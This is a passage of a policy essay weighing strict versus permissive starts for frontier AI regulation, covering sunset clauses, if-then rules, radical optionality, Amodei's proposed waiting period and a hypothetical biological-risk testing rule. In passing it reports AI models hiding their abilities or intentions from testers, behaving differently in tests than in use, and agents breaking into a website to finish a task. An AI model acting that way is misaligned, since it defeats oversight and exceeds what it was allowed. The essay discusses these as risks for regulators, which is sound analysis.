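Ball had already changed his position by September 2025, when he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he supported SB 53, California's milder successor to SB 1047. The abilities of new reasoning models had impressed him. He still thought most regulation premature, because early rules set institutions on a path that is hard to leave, but he made exceptions for transparency, whistleblower protection and well-understood threats such as biological weapons.

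The June dispute moved him further. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) wrote that in a few weeks America had gone from a system "implausibly laissez-faire for the level of risk" to an incomprehensibly strict one. He called for Congress to pass a law binding both the companies and the government. Ten days later, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complained that nobody, including the officials responsible for approvals, knew what a company must do to get a model approved. He proposed building on the state laws, with private auditors checking the labs under government supervision.

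This is consistent with the 2024 essay, which said that evidence of danger should lead to a better bill. But a frontier law already in place in June might have given officials the procedures that Ball found missing. He has since joined OpenAI, so his later views come from someone with a stake in the rules.

### A bird in the hand

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, criticises Ball and others for agreeing that AI could cause disasters but opposing every bill meant to prevent them. These critics object to vague terms, overworked enforcers and uneven burdens on small and large companies. Salib replies that these objections apply to any law, and that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to think legislators will pass it.

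Salib, who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, was defending New York's RAISE Act. As first passed, the act required developers who spent at least $100 million on training to write a safety plan and take appropriate precautions of their own choosing against disasters that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Events have largely supported Salib's view of Congress, which had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. They have also supported his guess that states would copy each other, since the laws of California, New York and Illinois now have similar transparency requirements. He was too pessimistic about what happens after a bill is defeated, because California passed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. He also did not foresee that a president hostile to AI safety rules would block a model within a year.

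New York later weakened the RAISE Act. Salib's argument is still a sound case for early law, but a law that lets companies develop what they like and write their own safety plans is not strict-first regulation. We can infer little from the case for such a law about whether governments should forbid frontier models until someone shows they are safe.

### Early rules can miss their target

Besides arguing that there will be time to tighten rules later, supporters of a permissive start argue that early rules will target the wrong thing, let rivals take the lead, become permanent bans, concentrate power, and cause deaths by delaying cures.

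Leicht illustrates the argument about targets with Singapore in the Second World War, which the British fortified against an attack from the sea and the Japanese army took by land from the north. Leicht fears that legislators will also aim at the wrong target with AI, as the EU and California did when they set thresholds that were outdated within a year or two. There is no reliable advance sign of where the technology is going. Tracking who buys advanced chips would not have revealed the shift to reasoning models, because those models use the same chips as earlier ones.

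The events of 2026 support this worry. The June order asks companies to share models before release, but Ball expects the most important decisions to come earlier, when a lab uses a new model internally to build the next one. In Europe, the makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds that this duty depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software, perhaps partly because the law was unclear about whether it had to.

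New proposals have the same problem. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline, or runs experiments and picks the best result, would count as self-improvement. A ban is hard to enforce if it doesn't specify whether it covers such cases.

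A badly aimed rule can also do harm. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a fictional safety researcher who has to spend her time fixing a model's trouble with tattooed faces because of an outdated law, while a more dangerous ability goes unexamined. Many people who have dealt with compliance departments will find this believable.

One answer is to choose a target that changes less. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of particular models or uses. Ball suggests identifying these developers by their research spending, which companies already track for tax purposes. This test would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic through every technical change since 2023.

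The argument about targets also favours waiting less than it seems to. Waiting for a stable target helps if the technology soon settles down, but if it keeps changing, the legislature will never act. Leicht himself opposed a moratorium on state laws because governments might suddenly need to respond.

### Rivals who don't stop

A country that restrains its own developers may only ensure that someone else builds the technology first. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) makes this argument on economic and military grounds. Amodei makes it on safety grounds, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

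The best reply comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. The accusation against Alibaba makes this more plausible. But the effect can't last long, since Chinese developers do their own research and would eventually catch up.

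How much this matters depends on how long a restriction has to last. A lead of a few months is long enough for a review of a few months. Lifland, whose group supplied the figures for Gan's model of pacing, thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. That plan assumes a pause would make China more willing to bargain, but a pause could instead encourage China to race ahead.

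The people building the models feel the same pressure. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which says that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools to slow down together do not yet exist. The rival-state argument is therefore a serious objection to a long national ban, but a much weaker one to testing, security rules or limits on publishing weights, which slow development only a little and leave less for a rival to take.

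### A pause that becomes permanent

*Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what a pause was or whether it would help. One of them, Matthew Barnett, worried that a pause would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years without a fixed end date.

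Barnett divides moratoria into two kinds. Some end quickly, like those on recombinant DNA in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014. Others turn into lasting bans, like those on above-ground nuclear tests and human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

Barnett thinks AI would follow the second path because nobody can prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so officials would hesitate to lift it, knowing that AI abilities could then jump almost overnight.

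Keeping the pause in place would get harder too. The price of computing halves every two or three years, so a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive would lose its effect within a decade. One estimate found that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for image recognition about every nine months. If that held for AI in general, the two trends together would cancel a tenfold price rise in about two years. Barnett concludes that a pause of several decades would probably need a global police state to stop people from training models and sharing ideas.

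A commenter on the essay found this very unlikely, because countries would sooner abandon the pause than accept such a state. This is a good reply, and it exposes a tension in the argument, since a pause that is so hard to enforce will probably collapse before it becomes permanent. Another commenter wanted governments to have the power to stop dangerous systems now, in case they couldn't build it later, and pointed out that a moratorium could exempt safe kinds of AI.

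The June restriction on Fable is a small piece of evidence against Barnett's fear. It had no end date, yet commercial and political pressure helped to end it in under three weeks. Human cloning never had as many paying customers to create such pressure. But the restriction covered only two models from one company, and development continued, so it is weak evidence about a worldwide halt. Barnett does not object to every strict rule. He is sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful AI, which would forbid deployment by default.

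### Power in the wrong hands

Restricting AI gives someone the power to decide who may build it. In 2025 Ball told Wiblin that open models might be the best protection against companies worth $50 trillion, and that early rules could eliminate those models. A licensing system designed around the largest developers would favor them.

The government's power is also a worry. Its planned tests are secret, and most of the work falls to the intelligence agencies. Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that few clear rules limit how the government may punish AI companies. Congress can't easily fix this by creating an independent regulator, because the Supreme Court ruled in June, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that presidents may dismiss the heads of nearly all such agencies.

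These are good reasons to fear a badly designed strict rule, but they don't make a good case for having no law, since the government took this power without one. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the result "an ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies are nominally free to release models but have to satisfy standards they can't see. Anthropic got its models back after promising to work with officials on future releases. A permissive rule that is abandoned in an emergency can leave officials with more discretion than a strict rule written beforehand.

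### Lives lost to delay

AI could speed up cures for disease and perhaps slow ageing, so holding it back may lead to more deaths. Barnett cites the economist Chad Jones, who finds that a surprisingly high risk of extinction can be worth accepting to get such benefits sooner. The usual answer is that extinction would also prevent all future lives, but Barnett objects that this treats people alive today as replaceable.

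The case for caution doesn't depend on counting future generations, though. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Even if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.7 points.

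Those thresholds are low for anyone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, but impossible to reach for anyone who puts it at one in a million. They also rest on the assumption that delay makes AI safer. Regulators could reduce the harm from delay by exempting narrow medical systems, as MIRI proposes, although some cures may need the general systems that MIRI would halt.

### Do the older cases apply?

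The successes in the historical record depended on conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Older case | What helped or hindered control | Closest match in AI | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Most research depended on one funder, in laboratories that could contain it | A few frontier developers | Private investors pay, and millions of people use the product |
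| Ozone | A few producers made gases that scientists could measure in the air | A few makers of advanced chips | No instrument detects a model's danger from outside, and AI has no harmless substitute |
| Encryption exports | Foreign companies sold the same software | Open-weight models | The best models are still closed, so their makers can withdraw them |

An AI regulator lacks the leverage over private labs that the NIH had over the researchers it funded. It also has no evidence as good as the findings on the K-12 strain of E. coli, because AI models can behave differently in tests than in use.

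The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, is a better precedent for regulating AI chips than for regulating AI models. MIRI considers chips a promising point of control because so few companies can make the most advanced ones, but warns that controlling them will become much less useful if the supply chain expands. A treaty could count chips roughly as the Montreal Protocol counted tonnes of CFCs. Governments would still have to decide which uses of the chips were dangerous, whereas a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it.

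The encryption controls of the 1990s are the closest precedent for regulating published models, and a discouraging one. Frontier models are easier to govern than encryption was, but only for the months before open models catch up. Whether it starts strict or permissive, a government can't count on having as long to correct a mistake as the NIH or the ozone treaty's members had.

### Misuse

For hacking, a short strict start is right if it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with a strong model before attackers get one like it. Mowshowitz argues that giving both sides the same model at once is not good enough, because attackers could do a lot of damage before the repairs were finished. If comparable models are already public, a permissive start is right, since a restriction would mostly hamper the defenders. The restriction should therefore last about as long as open models take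 to catch up.

Biological weapons are different because people can't be patched like software. MIRI thinks such weapons are easier to make than to defend against. If a model gives a novice substantial help, regulators should forbid publishing its weights even before anyone has misused it. If laboratory skills and equipment remain the main obstacle, as Ball argued in 2024, a permissive start is more defensible, particularly where companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. In both cases, a closed model with monitored users is safer than one with published weights.

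### Loss of control

The right order depends on whether small failures come before a catastrophic one and resemble it. If today's agents fail in the same ways as later, stronger ones, developers can learn from each incident, and a permissive start with compulsory reporting would be reasonable. A permissive start also requires companies to report incidents and to stop when the reports are bad. OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September, which shows that stopping is possible.

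If stronger models learn to hide their intentions, the evidence will become less reliable as the danger grows, and waiting for it would be a mistake. In 2023 Barnett thought the case for catastrophe was largely abstract, and expected AI to turn out more ethical than most people. The agent incidents weaken that optimism, although breaking into a website to finish a task is still far from aiming to overthrow anybody. A strict start is right if the chance of such concealment is more than tiny, the restriction covers work inside the labs as well as releases, and the delay produces safety research. The delay must also be no longer than the country's lead over its rivals, unless the restriction binds them too. If these conditions aren't met, a strict rule could give up the benefits of AI and leave most of the danger.

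### Slow social harm

Job losses, dependence on chatbots and the decline of shared news sources would develop visibly over years. People could find out which fears were justified, while a ban written beforehand would probably cover the wrong harms. A permissive start is right for these harms if researchers can get the data and governments then act on it.

Ball's own argument gives a reason to doubt the second part. He trusts governments to respond to sudden threats but concedes that they have struggled with slow ones such as the federal debt. The late response to social media fits that pattern. The worst case is a gradual concentration of power, because the people who gain from it also gain the means to prevent a correction. Starting with strict rules is right in that case if they limit the power itself, for instance by blocking mergers or exclusive government contracts, but licences that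 only the largest companies can afford would concentrate power further.

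## Rules built to change in either direction

A government that starts with the wrong rule can recover if it has a good way to change that rule. The NIH's revision procedure and the Montreal Protocol's adjustments both provided one. The table compares six other designs, including two recent proposals for AI: "radical optionality", in which a government prepares to regulate but holds off on heavy rules, and a legal waiting period before a new model may help build the next one.

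| Design | What sets off a change | Who decides | If nobody acts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The legislature | The rule ends | Routine renewal, or expiry under lobbying |
| Scheduled review | A date | Usually the agency that wrote the rule | The rule stays | The review changes nothing |
| If-then rule | A test result or an event | Whoever judges the test | The restriction stays off | The test misses the danger or gives an unclear result |
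| Radical optionality | Officials' judgement | Agencies and the legislature | AI stays lightly regulated | Nobody uses the powers |
| Waiting period | A much stronger model | An agency | The wait ends on schedule | It is too short or easy to avoid |
| Adaptive speed limit | New information about the danger | The regulator | The cap stays where it is | The regulator misjudges the danger |

### Sunset clauses

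A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This should help most with needless restrictions, because opponents can end them by blocking a renewal bill instead of passing a repeal.

American states have tried this on a large scale. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close state agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that 12 of the 36 had since repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law, and since 1978 it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 into others, although many of these were small boards.

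Sunset reviews have done less to remove rules that protect an established trade. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for occupations that a state had stopped licensing in the previous 40 years. They found eight cases, and some of those states later brought the licence back.

Legislators can also keep renewing a permissive rule. In 2004 Congress largely barred the FAA for eight years from regulating passenger safety on private spacecraft, so that the industry could gain experience first. Congress has extended this "learning period" several times, most recently to 2028.

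The opposite failure is that a useful rule expires. The federal ban on assault weapons and large magazines, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 after strong opposition from the gun lobby. Ten years was too short to learn whether the ban worked. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated it for the Justice Department, thought it was too early to judge its effect on crime because the law had exempted millions of magazines that people already owned.

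A rule can lapse even when almost everyone wants to keep it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants. One senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme expired that week.

Sunset clauses therefore suit restrictions whose accidental expiry would do little lasting harm. A temporary ban on publishing model weights is a poor candidate, because a company could publish the weights the day after the ban lapsed.

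### Reviews on a schedule

A scheduled review leaves the rule in place unless somebody decides to change it. Since 1980, American agencies have had to review a rule within ten years of issuing it if it significantly affects many small businesses. In 2007 the GAO studied nine agencies that had carried out more than 1,300 reviews of their rules over six years. Reviews required by law usually led to no change, while reviews the agencies chose to do led to changes more often.

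In 2014 the GAO looked at 246 reviews that agencies had completed under an order from President Obama, and more than 90 per cent had led the agency to revise, clarify or remove part of a rule. This probably reflects how agencies chose rules more than how well reviews work, since an agency that can choose will tend to pick rules it already wants to change. Compulsory review matters for the rules an agency would prefer not to reopen.

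In January 2021, the health department tried to enforce reviews by making most of its roughly 18,000 regulations expire automatically unless officials reviewed them in time. The next administration withdrew the plan before it took effect. Automatic expiry works only if the agency has enough staff to do the reviews, because otherwise good rules expire along with bad ones.

### If-then rules

An if-then rule takes effect only when a stated event or test result occurs. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued for such rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* in September 2024. In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users can't easily get that help. People who disagree about whether such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and developers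 can prepare the safeguards beforehand.

Companies were already writing policies like this. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to set danger thresholds for their own models. Laws have since made such policies compulsory but left most of the content to the companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. According to *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the EU's code of practice goes further by requiring a report on how each model complies with the company's plan.

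A company can rewrite a voluntary if-then rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that stopping would do little good while rivals carried on. It still uses such conditions. Parekh reports that by the end of November it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved.

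A fixed trigger can also go out of date, as the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. Five months after the legislature passed the bill, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature. An earlier draft of the bill did have a more flexible definition. But people whom a flexible rule might later cover have good reason to dislike it, and Winter and Bullock think the cost threshold was probably meant to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

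### Acting on an imperfect test

How much a capability test's result should change a regulator's mind depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of every 1,000 models at some level of ability are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It then flags 135 models, 40 of them dangerous, and passes 865, 10 of them dangerous.

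The last column shows the minimum ratio of harm to benefit that justifies a strict start. It uses the two-period example and assumes regulators always correct either rule.

| What the regulator knows | Chance that the model is dangerous | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | 20 |
| The test flagged it | 30% | about 3 |
| The test passed it | 1.2% | about 87 |
| The test passed it, but catches only 20% of dangerous models | 4.5% | about 22 |

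If the harm would be 50 times the benefit, the regulator should restrict a model before the test and permit it after a pass. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, the restriction should stay even after a pass, so this test can't change the decision. In the last row, models hide their abilities from testers, so a pass gives the regulator almost no information.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, criticises a related design in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a good case that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. The rule might also act too late, which Westover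 compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. Even if auditors could judge each deployment perfectly, someone could still steal a dangerous model that the company had built but not deployed.

Westover would start with limits that don't depend on judging each model, such as barring any model less than six months old from AI research. Inspectors could check compliance with such a limit more easily than a claim that a model is safe. But like other strict starting rules, the limit would still apply in full if the danger turned out to be small, so it would need a review date.

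Some regulators and companies can handle an unclear result sensibly. The developers who added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 treated doubt as a reason for caution, but this burdened them only modestly. A company facing a year's delay would be more tempted to treat the same result as a pass, so the rule should specify in advance how to treat unclear results.

### Radical optionality

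Winter and Bullock, who published their essay in April 2026, want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to write good ones. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years somebody will develop "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
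3. A technology this powerful, with major military uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the institutions for this, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The proposed preparations include mandatory reports to the government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security at AI labs, and a reserve of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. Most would cost companies little. The Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

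The plan also protects the states' power to regulate. Congress passes few laws. Winter and Bullock count only 27 in 2023. It would therefore probably not reverse a broad ban on state AI laws, or soon replace those laws with its own. For this reason, Winter and Bullock would let Congress override a state rule only after it has decided what the federal approach should be.

The plan is "radical" because it would put almost no limit on spending money or political capital. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being useless, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify trying it. This is a good argument for much larger budgets, but it is less help in deciding how to spend them, because it would justify almost any measure, and a government can't spend the same political capital on two bills.

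One of the four objections Winter and Bullock answer is that officials with new powers will be too eager to use them (see also Bullock 2026, a shorter version of the essay). They concede the risk but point out that most of the measures provide information and staff, not powers to stop anyone, and that elected officials can supervise agencies.

Another objection is that agencies with flexible powers are less democratic than legislatures. The reply is that an unprepared government is more likely to act undemocratically in a crisis, for instance by taking over AI development in a secret military project.

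Winter and Bullock give more weight to the objection that a government could use its power over AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite the Defense Department's use of broader emergency powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute as a reason for leaving such powers out of the plan. This avoids some abuse but leaves the plan without the fast powers a sudden catastrophe might require.

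They argue against leaving oversight to private auditors because somebody has to license the auditors, and only a government can force a reckless company to comply. Since 2023, companies have kept or changed their own promises as they chose, which supports this argument.

The main doubt is whether anyone would use the new capacity. A reader of Bullock's version approved of separating the power to act from the decision to act, but thought the decision would be the harder problem. In the two-period example, the plan is meant to raise t, the chance that regulators tighten a permissive rule in time. But t depends on both the government being ready and somebody deciding to act. If preparation raised the chance of being ready from 30 to 90 per cent, but ready officials acted in time in only a third of cases, t would triple from 10 to 30 per cent, and regulators would still fail to tighten the rule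 in time in 70 per cent of cases.

The historical cases justify the doubt. In 1998 the CFTC had staff who understood derivatives and wanted to regulate them, but Congress stopped it. The government's AI testing centre was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute over Fable in June 2026. A few if-then rules, which Winter and Bullock mention as one option, would strengthen the plan, so that acting on a clear warning wouldn't require a new decision.

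The fourth assumption also creates a timing problem. If preparation takes years and transformative AI could arrive sooner, a government that only prepares may not finish before then, so it would need some early restrictions to give itself time.

### A speed limit in law

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed going further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with an outline for a federal law. It still rejects a pause, but it would require:

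- **Risk assessments** each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- **Outside testing** by the government or licensed organisations. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators** with roughly the same access as employees.
- **A waiting period**, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help improve future models. An agency could lengthen it substantially.
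- **Capability thresholds** that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has begun its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

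The AI Futures Project has estimated how much various limits would slow AI down. Lifland covers the waiting periods and the postponed training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a different limit, a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
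| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capability research | About a year until AI research speeds up explosively |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they don't all count the delay to the same event. The figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, the wait would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

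Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days, comparing the wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour instead of stopping. The comparison is fair if a few more generations of models could be catastrophic and two weeks achieves nothing. But during the wait, Anthropic's staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, and evaluators can examine it before it helps build another. Whether 14 days is enough for that depends on how long good testing takes.

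### Regulatory capture, and the comparison with an adaptive speed limit

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but won't work for the many small custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

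According to Parekh, the outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most of the businesses that Sacks has in mind. It could still hurt a start-up trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for evaluators and audits with much less revenue than Anthropic has. The exemption could also leave smaller models outside the rules. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these models, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards.

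*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related objection to the September essay, arguing that Amodei shouldn't be trusted to decide the speed of the race because he runs the company that was winning it. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but a weak reason to reject the essay's ideas. A waiting period sets back the leader more than anyone else, since the leader has the strongest model to use. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass tougher rules in most areas and, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would usually ask for the opposite.

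Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability is developed. An adaptive speed limit does this directly. Amodei's waiting period limits how soon a company can use each new model for research, but not how large the next step in ability may be. A company could respond by taking fewer, bigger steps, which would be worse if the danger comes mainly from big jumps.

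The outline's capability thresholds are closer to a speed limit, because they tie the permitted level to progress on safety. The two designs share a weakness, which is that somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is. As Amodei describes the waiting period, the agency could lengthen it, but he gives no way to shorten it if the fear proves exaggerated. A legislature could fix this by adding a review date.

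In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and warns that policymakers will otherwise hastily adopt a flawed version. They may soon have a chance to do better. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders want a bill, although Trump may resist it.

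### One rule, run on good news and bad

A hypothetical rule for models that might help people make biological weapons shows how the pieces could work together. It applies to every new model above a set level of ability.

A licensed outside tester gives two groups of novices a harmless written task that resembles part of making a pathogen. One group may use the model and the internet, and the other may use only the internet. The trigger compares the gap between their success rates with a limit of 5 percentage points. The head of the national testing agency must apply the result within seven days.

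| Test result | The company's own service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (the default) | Vetted users only | Forbidden |
| Gap clearly below 5 points | Open to the public | Allowed |
| Unclear | Open to the public, with monitoring | Forbidden; retest within 90 days |
| Gap clearly above 5 points | Vetted users only | Forbidden |

"Clearly" means that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well, lies on one side of the limit.

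Every 12 months, the agency head must publish a decision on whether the task and the limit still make sense. If the head misses the deadline, the limits on the company's own service expire, because the agency can reimpose them within a week. The ban on publishing weights stays in force, because nobody can undo a publication. A company can, however, ask a court to order a decision within 60 days.

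In the good-news case, the first test has 200 people in each group. Ten per cent succeed without the model and 12 per cent with it, a gap of 2 points. The interval runs from about −3 to 7, so the result is unclear, and the company opens its service to the public but keeps the weights private. The tester then repeats the trial with 1,000 people in each group and gets the same success rates. The interval now runs from about −0.3 to 4.3, so the company may publish the weights. If the first test takes two months and the second takes three, the public gets the service after two months and the weights after five, without a legislative vote.

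The company's next model raises the success rate from 10 to 22 per cent. With 200 people in each group, the interval for the increase runs from about 6 to 18 percentage points, so the service stays limited to vetted users. The company adds safeguards and asks for a retest with them in place, and this time the increase is close to zero. The company can then open the service, but it still can't publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

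Somebody might later find a way to get far more help from the first model than the tests had revealed. The agency could restrict the company's service again within a week, but it could do nothing about the published copies. The rule's worst mistake would therefore come after a good test result, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before a company publishes weights than before it opens a service.

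A foreign developer might also publish an equally capable model first. The domestic ban would then protect almost nobody, and the agency head should bring the yearly review forward.
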